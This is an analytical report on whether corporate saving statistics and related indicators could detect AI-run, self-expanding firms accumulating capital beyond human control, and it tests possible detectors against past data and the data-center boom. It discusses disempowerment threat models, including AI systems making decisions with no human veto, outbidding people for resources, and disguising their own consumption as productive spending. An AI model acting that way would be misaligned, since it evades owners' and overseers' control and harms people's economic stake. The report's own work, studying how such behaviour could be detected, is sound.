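# Detecting AI-controlled capital accumulation from aggregate corporate saving data

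## What is the concern, and what does corporate saving measure?

Corporate saving is what corporations keep from their income after paying wages, taxes, interest and dividends. Statistical offices publish it in the national accounts, the system of tables that also yields GDP. Nonfinancial corporations in the United States saved $796 billion in 2025, net of wear and tear on their equipment, according to *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Net Saving Excluding Foreign Earnings Retained Abroad*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The figure was $689 billion in 2023 and $567 billion in 2024, so it varies a lot from year to year.

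Economists usually study corporate saving to understand investment or the balance between corporate and household saving. Some writers on AI risk have given a newer reason to study it. They fear an economy in which AI systems run companies that reinvest their earnings in their own growth and pay little to any person. A company that keeps what it earns has high saving more or less by definition, so national saving figures might help detect such companies. Whether they can depends on what exactly the fear is and on what statisticians count as saving.

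### The economic argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Its economic argument starts from the observation that modern economies serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments to labor have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. People earn money by working, and what they buy guides what companies produce. If AI systems do the work instead, by default money would no longer go mainly to workers, and households would lose influence over what companies produce.

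Control over decisions shifts at the same time. The paper predicts that AI systems will become better and faster than managers at choosing investments and suppliers, so a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. Other pressures also favor replacing people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for software. And once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, so automation becomes more necessary and happens sooner.

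Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP grows quickly and everything looks fine, but almost all activity might eventually go to AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure working toward goals that mean nothing to any human. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Either outcome can come about without anyone choosing it, as each company tries to keep up with its competitors. The paper also calls for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, and economic statistics might help with this.

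### But the companies have shareholders

This story leaves out that a company with no human workers still has owners, who get the profits. The paper partly concedes this, allowing that people might still benefit through capital ownership or redistribution even as labor's share of income falls toward zero.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, with a small fraction of humans holding most of it, but he doesn't expect humans as a whole to lose it to AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income is capital income and goes to the humans who own the capital. If they do earn wages, competition from ever more copies should push those wages down toward the cost of running the copies, which leaves the systems nothing to save. If wages stay above that cost, governments can tax the AI systems' income. Davidson also sees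 no reason for competition to make AI systems into owners. A human owner can hand over every decision to an AI system, check nothing, and compete well, because the system is still making money for the owner.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that holding an index fund protects people only if the fund keeps up with wherever the growth is, which is hard when technology is remaking the economy. He drew on an earlier essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which disputes that humanity would stay in charge by default, even if it owned all the capital at the start. He added that property rights and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely more on the state once wages are gone. *Give AIs a stake in the future* proposes a quite different remedy but starts from the same dependence, since humanity's whole stake would rest on today's laws,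 contracts and property rights surviving. Finally, Kulveit argued that an institution can collect income in someone's name while that person has little say over it. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the king's name that he cannot spend as medieval kings could spend what its predecessors collected.

Davidson was not convinced. He replied that people would not need index funds because AI systems could invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for clients today. He also asked why the state would matter more than it does now. A participant who stepped in for Kulveit answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The same participant pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. Someone else noted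 that this barrier favors rich humans with access and holds back AI systems at least as much as people.

Davidson's argument is stronger than the replies on the narrow question of who owns the shares, because none of them describes a plausible way for most shares to pass out of human ownership. The replies do show how ownership could come to mean little, and one commenter's remark on this is the most useful for anyone studying saving data. The commenter suggested that AI systems could blur the lines between consumption, trade, employment and capital spending. Davidson found this a distinctive route, in which an AI system could tilt the economy toward its own preferences by passing off its own consumption as spending that helps production. The shareholders would still own everything and the accounts would show a growing company, but the shareholders would never receive the surplus.

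### Three properties that come apart

The concern combines three features a company might have: AI systems make its decisions, it spends its earnings on its own growth, and no person has a claim to its profits. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes all three, though it mentions ownership only briefly, in a remark that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves". A company with all three features would be alarming, but each can exist without the others.

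An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make the main operating and investment decisions with no effective human veto. An example is a shipping company where AI systems choose the routes, buy the ships and arrange the loans, and no manager can overrule them. In this example the company isn't growing, and its profit clearly belongs to one family, which owns every share and receives the entire profit each year.

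A firm can be self-expanding while a human runs it and humans hold the claim on it. Suppose the founder of a highly automated data center company makes every important decision herself and holds the shares along with a few pension funds. The company employs hardly anyone, has never paid a dividend, and spends every spare dollar on its next building.

Ownership is the hardest property to isolate, because nearly every chain of ownership ends with a person. A hypothetical exception is a pair of insurance brokers that, after a series of mergers, hold all of each other's shares, though company law in many countries restricts such arrangements. Neither company has a human owner, but human directors make all the decisions. Each year they distribute the surplus to staff as bonuses that nobody has a right to demand, and neither company expands.

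Corporate saving directly measures only how a company uses its earnings. The shipping company and the brokers keep only what they need to replace worn-out equipment, while the data-center operator keeps a great deal more. A search for high saving would therefore pick out the data-center operator, the only one of the three where humans both make the decisions and own the company.

Even people who hold a claim on capital may have little control over it. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, distinguishes between receiving income from capital and controlling the capital. It considers a world after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). A basic income gives citizens money, but they can influence companies only through the politicians they vote for. A sovereign wealth fund lets the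 state vote as a shareholder on their behalf. If citizens hold the shares themselves, they can vote them directly. A citizen could receive the same payment under all three arrangements but have very different amounts of control.

National accounts have no line for AI-controlled capital accumulation. The United Nations draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, states in its chapter on institutional units that "corporations are ultimately controlled by their shareholders". This premise is reasonable for ordinary companies, but it is the kind Kulveit criticizes in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. Kulveit's complaint is that economists let the numbers change in their pictures of the future but assume that the underlying structure stays the same.

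### From value added to net lending

In *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving*, Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2016) derive corporate saving from a series of accounting identities, which a single hypothetical company can illustrate.

The company's gross value added is its output minus what it bought from others and used up in production, such as materials, electricity and rented software. If gross value added is 100 and the company pays 60 in wages, its gross operating surplus is 40, assuming for simplicity that all its taxes fall on profits. Out of that 40, it pays 10 in taxes, 5 in interest and 10 in dividends.

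- Gross saving = 100 − 60 − 10 − 5 − 10 = 15
- Net saving = gross saving − depreciation = 15 − 12 = 3
- Net lending = gross saving − investment = 15 − 14 = 1

Only 1 of the 15 the company saved went into the bank. The other 14 went into buildings and equipment in the same year, but 12 of that only replaced what wore out, so the company's capital grew by 2. Adding the 1 in the bank gives net saving of 3, which is a better guide than gross saving to whether the company is getting bigger. Gross saving can be high even in a company that isn't growing, particularly if its machines wear out fast.

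Net lending is whatever remains after investment, and the company has to put it somewhere: a deposit, a bond, a repaid loan. In the wording of the United Nations' *Financial account*, a draft chapter of the same standard, a surplus is net lending and a shortfall is net borrowing. One party's lending is another's borrowing, so in an economy without foreign trade the balances of all the sectors must sum to zero. In an open economy they sum to what the country lends to the rest of the world. (Small capital transfers also enter the official calculation.)

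A company can save much more than it spends on expansion. Chen and colleagues report that Apple generally invested 20 to 30% of its value added, while its saving rose to nearly 60% by 2013. Apple, which had human managers and ordinary shareholders throughout, also accumulated cash and bought back its own shares.

Suppose AI systems replace most of the invented company's workers, wages fall from 60 to 10, and nothing else about the business changes. If the company pays the extra 50 to shareholders as dividends, dividends rise to 60 and saving stays at 15. If it keeps the money, dividends stay at 10 and saving rises to 65. (In practice, competition might force prices down, or the company might rent its AI systems from someone else, and then part of the 50 would never appear in its value added.) In this example, saving seems to show whether the surplus reaches the owners, which is the question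 Davidson and Kulveit argued over. It may not show this for real companies, because they have another way of paying their owners besides dividends.

### Why a buyback leaves saving unchanged

In a share buyback, a company pays shareholders cash for some of their shares. Suppose the invented company, with wages back at 60, buys back 5 worth of its stock. Here are its accounts next to those of an otherwise identical company that pays the same 5 as an extra dividend.

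| | No extra payment | Buyback of 5 | Extra dividend of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross value added | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wages, taxes and interest | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Dividends | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| **Gross saving** | **15** | **15** | **10** |
| Net saving (depreciation 12) | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Net lending (investment 14) | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Cash paid for own shares | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Change in cash held | +1 | −4 | −4 |

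Both companies that paid out the extra 5 end the year with the same cash, and their shareholders have received the same amount. Yet the company that bought back shares has saved 15 and the one that paid a dividend has saved 10, because statisticians record a dividend as income leaving the company. They treat a buyback as an exchange of financial items, in which the company gives up cash and cancels a liability to its shareholders. There is some logic to the distinction, since a shareholder who sells has given up an asset, while one who collects a dividend still has her shares.

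The statisticians considered changing the rule. The IMF's *1.32 Recording of share buybacks* describes an alternative that would have recorded an imaginary dividend, followed by an imaginary reinvestment of the same amount. One worry was that a government could manipulate its accounts by buying a company's shares in the market, selling them back during a buyback at a convenient moment, and recording the result as revenue. An expert group decided in March 2023 to keep the existing treatment. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) adopted the 2025 standard in June of that year, and the standard makes the existing treatment explicit.

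Buybacks are large enough for this to matter. Companies worldwide bought back a record $1.46 trillion of their own shares in 2025, equal to 75% of what they paid in dividends, according to a Capital Group study reported in the financial magazine The Asset. The ratio was 147% in the United States and 13% in Australia. At the American ratio, the invented company would buy back 14.7 on top of its dividend of 10, which is nearly all of its recorded saving. An American company and an Australian one could therefore return the same amount to shareholders and look very different in the saving data.

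Buybacks seem to have had a limited effect on past trends in corporate saving. In company-level data, Chen and colleagues found that changes in buybacks net of new share issues explained only a moderate part of the changes in saving and net lending. However, their national accounts data end in 2013, and the Capital Group study reports that buybacks grew by 123% over the past decade, so the effect may now be larger. Using the level of saving to measure what companies held back from their shareholders requires subtracting buybacks, net of new shares issued. For the company in the table, this reduces saving from 15 to 10.

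### Ordinary reasons to keep profits

Even with that correction, many companies keep most of what they earn for reasons unrelated to AI. Global corporate saving had been rising for three decades before AI-run firms became a concern. Detecting AI control would require ruling out at least investment booms, taxes, and private or offshore ownership as explanations.

A company with good projects often prefers to fund them with its own money, because lenders want collateral and issuing new shares is expensive. It can pay its shareholders nothing for years with their approval, because they expect larger payments later. During those years, its saving looks the same as that of a company that will never pay. The two differ in their future payouts, which cannot be recorded in this year's accounts.

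Taxes can raise corporate saving in several ways. Where dividends are taxed more heavily than capital gains, shareholders may prefer the company to keep the money. Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that some American multinationals built up cash to avoid the tax they would have owed on bringing foreign profits home. A tax cut can also raise saving without anyone deciding to save more, because managers dislike changing dividends. If the invented company's taxes fall from 10 to 6 and its dividend stays the same, its gross saving rises from 15 to 19.

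Private owners may not need dividends. A family that fully controls a company can leave its wealth there for decades and take it out when it likes. Outsiders see little beyond the high retention, because private companies in many places publish few details about themselves or their owners.

Foreign ownership can reduce a company's measured saving to zero. When a foreign company has a large enough stake to count as a direct investor, statisticians treat its share of the retained profits as if the subsidiary had paid them out and the parent had immediately reinvested them. An enterprise owned entirely by direct investors therefore has no saving (IMF 2003). The IMF's *Asymmetric Treatment of Retained Earnings* points out that statisticians don't do this for shareholders who live in the same country as the company, and record only dividends as their income. So if the invented company's shareholders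 all live at home, its net saving is 3. If a foreign parent bought the whole company and ran it the same way, its net saving would be 0. A self-expanding AI-run firm wholly owned by a foreign holding company would also show no net saving, however fast it grew.

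## What would self-expanding AI-run firms look like in national accounts?

Leave foreign owners aside for now, and suppose that a self-expanding AI-run firm's saving stays in the accounts of the country where it operates. How fast can it grow? Two numbers settle this. One is the return r that it earns each year on its capital, after wages, taxes, interest and depreciation. The other is the share ρ of this profit that it retains. If it neither borrows nor issues shares, all its new capital has to come out of retained profit:

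- Profit = r × capital
- Net saving = ρ × r × capital
- Growth rate of capital = net saving ÷ capital = ρr

A firm with capital of 100 that earns 20% and pays no dividend adds 20 to its capital in the first year, and at that pace it doubles in just under four years. If it paid out half its profit, it would grow 10% a year instead. If its machines also lose 10 of their value in the first year and it replaces what wore out, its gross saving and gross investment are both 30, and its net lending is zero. Such firms would therefore show up in the accounts as high saving, equally high investment, no dividends, and no net lending.

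Suppose three founders run and wholly own a young company that makes warehouse robots. It has value added of 40, pays 5 in wages and 5 in taxes, and pays no dividend because the founders would rather build a second factory. Gross saving and investment are both 30, so net lending is zero. If the AI-run firm has the same value added, wages and taxes, its income and capital accounts are identical to this company's.

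Real companies depart from the formula in both directions. A young, venture-backed company grows faster than ρr and shows net borrowing, while a very profitable one may run out of projects to invest in and show net lending. An AI-run firm could do either. It could also expand by buying shares in other companies. Statisticians count this as a financial purchase, so the expansion would appear as net lending rather than investment.

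### Would competition favor firms that pay nobody?

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) gives a reason to expect many such firms, based on a process resembling natural selection. His thought experiment assumes that engineers can make AI systems pursue the goals they are given, that technology has advanced about as far as it can, and that governments leave markets almost entirely alone. Under these conditions, firms that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, even if nobody programmed them to grow at people's expense.

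Pueyo takes from several schools of economics the idea that a firm's growth depends heavily on its retained earnings. He writes the retained earnings of all firms together roughly as follows:

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is what firms produce from labor L, capital K and natural resources. Wages are w, depreciation is δ, taxes minus subsidies are g, and the dividends and interest that firms pay to households on each unit of capital are i. Apart from small items, RE is net corporate saving, which statistical offices already publish.

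A firm that shrinks any of the terms with a minus sign keeps more and grows faster. Pueyo is unsure about labor, because machines need scarce minerals that human bodies don't, so people might keep some jobs at subsistence pay. He is more confident about i. Firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms with no effective owner, or to firms owned by other firms, since payments between firms cancel out in the total. Shareholders perform a service by deciding where capital goes, but he cites an estimate that automated systems already determined between half and two-thirds of US share trading. He compares people who would live on profits without providing that service to parasites. Natural parasites survive heavy losses by reproducing intensively, and he can't imagine an equivalent strategy for shareholders.

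The formula ρr shows how strong this selection might be. Suppose two firms start at the same size and both earn 10% a year, but one retains all its profit and the other pays out 40%. They grow at 10% and 6% a year, so the first is twice as large as the second after 19 years and more than six times as large after 50.

That advantage comes from retaining profits, though, and a firm with human owners can also retain all of its profits, as the robot company does. Its founders can go without dividends for decades while their shares gain value, and they fall behind only once they start taking money out. Until then, Tom Davidson's objection from the earlier debate holds, and human ownership is no competitive handicap.

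Owners can also speed up growth by buying new shares, which Pueyo's equation leaves out. People buy the shares because they expect payments later. Suppose a firm earns 10% on its capital, pays out 40% of its profit, and raises new money each year equal to 8% of its capital. It grows 14% a year and overtakes a firm that earns the same return, retains everything and grows 10%. An ownerless firm can't sell shares without acquiring owners, although it could borrow. The return also matters as much as the retained share. A firm that keeps all its profit but earns only 5% grows more slowly than one that earns 10% and keeps 60% of it. Pueyo's argument is therefore a fairly good reason to expect firms with high retention to outgrow others, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have no owners.

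His argument also depends heavily on a political assumption. He expects governments to find it very hard to reserve part of the wealth for people, because global competition has already shifted power to markets and because nobody knows how to write rules for such varied software. He may be right, but the selection argument doesn't establish this.

### Who would buy the output?

If firms pay households almost nothing, households can't buy much, and it seems the firms should run out of customers. The economist Alex Imas illustrates this worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with a parable that Tom Cunningham suggested to him. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. Someone invents nets that fish by themselves, and the workers all move to the coconut groves. Then someone invents an automatic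 harvester. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, so total demand is 200 items a day, but the machines could produce 10,000. The owners have no reason to build more machines, and most of the ones they have sit idle.

Imas then gives a numerical example. At the start, labor receives 60% of income, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents, so average spending is 62 cents per extra dollar. People also buy 38 worth of goods regardless of income, so GDP is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. After automation, labor's share falls to 5% and average spending to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of consumption only to 40, because people can use only so much of anything. GDP therefore falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though technology has improved enormously.

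In this version, the money that owners don't spend drops out of demand. Imas points out that in a frictionless economy, interest rates would fall until firms borrowed the unspent money and invested it. When he adds investment to the model, keeping GDP at 100 requires firms to invest over 50% of output, compared with 15% before. He considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. If interest rates can't fall far enough, output settles at about 37.

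He thinks weak demand could hold growth below what many forecasts suggest, but he doesn't expect AI to shrink the economy. For that to happen, labor's share of income would have to collapse almost completely, rich people would have to stop finding new things to want, and governments would have to do nothing in response.

Pueyo answers the objection in his thought experiment. When households have no income, he writes, demand consists of what firms buy from each other to invest. A chip maker orders a power station, the power company orders robots, and the robot maker orders chips. These orders are real, and GDP counts investment just as it counts groceries. Pueyo grants that all this activity "would serve no purpose", but he thinks it would happen anyway because the firms that grow are the ones that survive.

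The two arguments differ over why firms invest. In Imas's model, firms invest because they expect customers, and the chain of customers ends with a person who eats the fish. Pueyo's argument requires firms that expand for the sake of expanding, machines that can make all of their own inputs, enough energy and materials, and a government that lets the expansion continue. In this closed loop, r would depend less on prices than on how quickly machines can build more machines. Pueyo doesn't claim that the loop would grow as fast as possible, since firms that each pursue their own growth might not maximize the growth of the whole.

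The Imas and Pueyo scenarios also imply different statistics. In the economy that Imas worries about, firms have more profit than they want to invest. Somebody else has to borrow the difference, and if nobody does, output and profits fall until the gap closes. In Pueyo's economy, saving and investment rise together, corporate net lending stays near zero, and consumption shrinks as a share of GDP. The investment share would pass the 50% that Imas finds unrealistic and keep rising. Consumer spending still makes up most of US GDP, so this economy would eventually look very different from today's, but the change might be hard to notice for a long time before then.

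### How long before the totals move

Suppose a group of AI-run firms accounts for 0.1% of corporate saving, which would be about $0.8 billion for American nonfinancial corporations in 2025. Suppose also that the saving of all other firms grows 5% a year. If the group's saving grows at rate g, the ratio of its saving to everyone else's is multiplied by (1 + g) ÷ 1.05 each year. The table gives how many years, to the nearest half year, the group takes to reach a given share of the total.

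| Growth of the group's saving | 5% of the total | 20% of the total | 50% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 85 | 118.5 | 148.5 |
| 30% a year | 18.5 | 26 | 32.5 |
| 100% a year | 6 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The middle row is already an extreme case. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) calls growth of the world economy explosive when it passes 30% a year. By the formula above, a firm that raises no outside money and pays out nothing must earn 30% on its capital to grow at that rate, and 100% to double every year.

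AI-run firms would be hard to detect in total corporate saving even if they accounted for 5% of it. The total grows at the average of AI-run and other firms' growth rates, weighted by their shares of saving. If other firms' saving grows 5% a year and AI-run firms' saving grows 30%, the total grows 6.25%. If AI-run firms' saving doubles every year, the total grows 9.75%. US corporate saving fell by about 18% in 2024 and then rose by about 40% in 2025. An extra one to five percentage points of growth would be hard to distinguish from swings of that size, at least until several years of data had come in.

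Faster growth is easier to detect but leaves less time to respond, and waiting for a clearer signal shortens that time further. The group that grows 30% a year takes about 14 years to go from 5% of corporate saving to half of it, which leaves some time to respond. The group that doubles every year takes four and a half years.

### A false alarm, 1980 to 2015

Researchers should first test any proposed detector on data from a period without AI-run firms. In a summary of their published results, Chen and colleagues report that global corporate saving rose from roughly 9% of world GDP in 1980 to almost 14% in 2015. Virtually no AI-run firms existed in those years, but someone who attributed the whole increase to them would have wrongly concluded in 2015 that they did about 35% of the world's corporate saving.

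This person also couldn't have dismissed the rise as peculiar to a few countries. Chen and colleagues found an upward trend in over two-thirds of the 52 countries with at least ten years of data, including all ten of the largest economies. Most of the rise took place within industries and within groups of firms of similar age and size, and it wasn't concentrated in young or large companies, so looking for a suspicious type of firm wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

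Corporate saving rose because labor's share of income fell and profits rose, while dividends stayed about constant as a share of GDP, so companies kept the additional profit. The same thing happened to the invented company in the previous section when AI systems replaced most of its workers and it left its dividend unchanged. Saving is harder to use as a warning because ordinary companies with human managers and shareholders produced this pattern worldwide for 35 years.

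A detector based on growth rates might work better, but it would still struggle to distinguish small AI-run firms from the drift after 1980. Corporate saving rose relative to world GDP by about 1.2% a year over the period. In the 30% example, if GDP grows 5% a year, total corporate saving would outgrow GDP by about the same amount when AI-run firms account for 5% of that saving. A rule strict enough to exclude the earlier drift would therefore miss the AI-run firms until they were considerably larger.

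Testing for a rise in both saving and investment works better. A self-expanding firm invests what it saves, whereas corporate investment as a share of world GDP stayed fairly stable while saving rose. The corporate sector went from borrowing to lending, and used the surplus to buy back shares, repay debt and accumulate cash. This test would not have flagged that period. But any ordinary investment boom would meet its condition, and current spending on data centers might too. The test would also miss AI-run firms that accumulate financial assets.

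### Other signals economists watch

Economists have proposed other ways to notice an economy that has begun to expand without people. William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was about to push growth past some boundary, after which it would keep accelerating. He proposed six tests:

1. Capital and labor are gross substitutes, which here means that when capital gets cheaper, firms switch to it so heavily that its share of income rises.
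2. Productivity growth is speeding up.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. Capital is growing relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating pace.
5. Computers and software make up a growing part of capital.
6. A growing amount of productivity growth is missing from the standard accounts.

He concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. The first test has since run into a theoretical problem. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which production generates data, data makes machines more productive, and machines take over more tasks. Growth in their model eventually explodes while wages stagnate, yet capital and labor need not be gross substitutes at any point along the way. Machines can perfectly replace workers within each task, but the tasks still depend on each other across the economy. An economist who estimated how easily capital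 replaces labor in the economy as a whole could therefore find no sign of the coming explosion, even with the economy on its way to full automation.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents the most developed successor to Nordhaus's list, the Transformation Tracker, which is updated monthly. The tracker uses twelve American data series to detect a regime in which accumulating capital can drive growth on its own, a definition given in the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The lab keeps Nordhaus's second, third and fifth tests but drops the first and sixth because they are hard to measure regularly.

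It drops Nordhaus's fourth indicator, the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could move either way. Companies may install a lot of equipment before it raises output much, but eventually each machine should produce more and the ratio should fall. The growth formula also implies that the fastest-growing firms would lower the ratio. A firm that grows 30% a year from its own earnings must earn at least 30% on its capital, so its capital can't exceed about 3.3 years of its output net of depreciation. If it doubles every year, the limit is one year's net output.

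One of the lab's additions, the network-adjusted private capital share, comes close to measuring Pueyo's closed loop. It is the part of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately goes to capital, counting every supplier down the chain. Suppose a server sells for $100. Its maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 as the return on its own capital and pays $50 to suppliers. If 60% of that $50 ultimately goes to capital, the network-adjusted share is ($30 + $30) / $100, or 60%. At 100%, no worker would be paid at any stage, and the lab would regard the product as part of a full loop of self-replication. The lab tracks this share for electronics and also the highest share in any industry.

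The lab's researchers orient each series so that a rise points to transformation, then fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model lets each deviation from the trend depend on earlier ones, as deviations in slow-moving economic data tend to do. They then simulate thousands of possible paths after 2019, assuming the trend went flat in 2010 and allowing for error in the fitted trend. If the latest one-year average reaches the 95th percentile of these paths, they call the evidence strong. Between the 80th and 95th percentiles they call it mild, at the 20th or below they count it against transformation, and otherwise they call it neutral.

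The edition of July 1, 2026 gave these readings:

| Evidence for transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; both network-adjusted capital shares |

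The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It reached the same conclusion in its June edition, with one fewer mild reading. A Federal Reserve (2026) note published on July 17 also finds only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment, with the real effects concentrated in certain parts of the economy.

The two strong readings are weaker evidence than they sound, because the comparison assumes a trend that went flat in 2010. A series that merely kept rising at its old pace therefore ends up well above the simulated paths. The lab chose this deliberately, since it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence, and it describes both series as continuing their historical rise. Neither reading requires that anything changed when modern AI arrived. A rising capital share is also the other side of the falling labor share that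 drove up corporate saving before 2015, so this indicator could easily repeat the same false alarm. Even if all twelve series had really stayed flat, we would expect two or three to show mild or strong evidence by chance.

The network-adjusted shares are more informative about self-expansion, and they don't point toward it. The electronics share is flat or slightly down, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Firms that make machines, and their suppliers, still spend a good deal on labor.

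But all twelve indicators could turn strong in two very different countries: one where a public fund holds every share on behalf of the citizens and human managers run the companies, and one where AI systems run companies that nobody owns. Capital's share of income could be close to 100% in both, because statisticians calculate it without regard to who receives the money. The network-adjusted share has the same limitation. Interest rates, electricity and productivity don't identify who owns the capital either. The computing indicators show what the capital consists of, but not whether a board or an AI system ordered a data center.

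The indicators can also miss AI-run firms. Companies like the AI-run shipping firm from the previous section, which never grows, could take over the entire shipping industry without moving any of the twelve series much.

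## Can the 2024–2026 data-center boom be told apart from self-expanding capital?

A test that looks for saving and investment rising together would already flag the data-center boom. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are building AI data centers so fast that their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to pay for them, and together they have cut most of their payouts to shareholders. But all five have human managers and ordinary shareholders, so they are not ownerless, AI-run firms. Would any other figure distinguish them from such firms?

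### Where the five companies' cash went

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests anything. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, which here means purchases of buildings and equipment. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, a Reuters analysis of company reports, compared the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. The table puts these figures into the terms of the national accounts. Operating cash flow minus dividends is roughly gross saving, and subtracting capital spending from that leaves roughly net lending. (The article's growth rates and payout shares imply the 2025 figures for cash flow and capital spending.)

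| Billions of dollars | Jan–Sep 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 422 | 543 |
| Dividends | 34 | 37 |
| **Rough gross saving** | **388** | **506** |
| Capital spending | 278 | 557 |
| **Rough net lending** | **110** | **−51** |
| Buybacks | 82 | 14 |
| Cash left over, or shortfall | 28 | −65 |

Free cash flow fell from $144 billion to −$14 billion. The companies covered the $65 billion shortfall by drawing on reserves, borrowing or selling shares.

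Together, the five companies have near-zero free cash flow and have nearly stopped buying back shares, but this isn't true of each one. Alphabet and Meta bought back $66.5 billion of their shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in 2026, which explains nearly the whole fall in buybacks. Amazon hadn't bought any since 2022. Microsoft is still buying, and Business Today's *Microsoft raises $25 billion as AI investments accelerate* (2026) puts its free cash flow for the September quarter at $18.6 billion. For the same quarter, Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, its second negative quarter in a row, and Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports −$2.1 billion for Meta, its first negative figure in over a decade.

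Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found operating cash flow growing about 23% a year and capital spending about 70%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly what happened. Spending exceeded cash flow at Alphabet and Meta earlier than their own trends implied, though a single quarter can easily depart from the trend.

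The end of buybacks does not change recorded saving, because buybacks were never deducted from it. A rough estimate of the five companies' gross saving rose by 30% between the two periods. The amount they held back from shareholders, which is that saving minus buybacks, rose by about 61%, from $306 billion to $492 billion. This understates the change, because companies also sold new shares. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion that way in the September quarter, nearly as much as all five spent on buybacks in nine months.

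Part of the extra cash came from a tax change. Alphabet (2025) reported that its operating cash flow was affected by a US law, enacted in July 2025, that lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and write off eligible equipment faster. Companies that invest heavily get the largest deductions, so the law raises saving most at companies that are already expanding.

Cash flow is only a rough guide to national-accounts saving, since it covers the companies' operations worldwide and depends on when bills get paid. Reported profit would be a worse guide, because it can include increases in the value of shares, which statisticians don't count as income and so leave out of corporate saving. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mostly on its stake in the AI company Anthropic.

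### Amazon in 2025 fits the pattern almost exactly

As the previous section described, a self-expanding firm's accounts show high saving, equally high investment, no dividends and no net lending. Amazon pays no dividend, and its results for three successive years show it passing through this state.

| Year to September, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 112.7 | 130.7 | 168.3 |
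| Capital spending, net of sales and incentives | 65.0 | 115.9 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 47.7 | 14.8 | −42.4 |

In the first year, Amazon generated far more cash than it invested. In the second, Amazon (2025) reinvested 89% of its operating cash flow and paid its shareholders nothing. Apart from the small surplus, its accounts that year look like those of a company that exists to enlarge itself, even though Andy Jassy was running it and its shareholders could sell their shares at any time.

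By the third year of the boom, Amazon (2026) was spending a quarter more than its operations brought in. Murugaboopathy reports that in the three months to September it spent $75.9 billion against operating cash flow of $42.4 billion, and raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. An analyst who treated heavy borrowing as a sign of ordinary human control would have concluded that people controlled Amazon in 2026 but not in 2025, although nothing relevant about its managers or owners had changed.

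### Borrowing that stays off the balance sheet

Bonds are the most visible source of outside money. *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle* (Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia) reports that large cloud companies and data-center developers issued more than $313 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 through late October, almost three times the total for 2025.

Other borrowing is harder to see. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a common arrangement it calls "shadow borrowing". A separate company, often a joint venture, buys or builds the data center. Several investors put in equity, and the company borrows the rest from private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to businesses) and other institutions. The technology company usually takes a minority stake,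 signs a long lease and may guarantee some of the obligations. Its rent then pays the lenders. The technology company thus has years of running expenses instead of a large upfront cost, and most of the debt never appears on its balance sheet.

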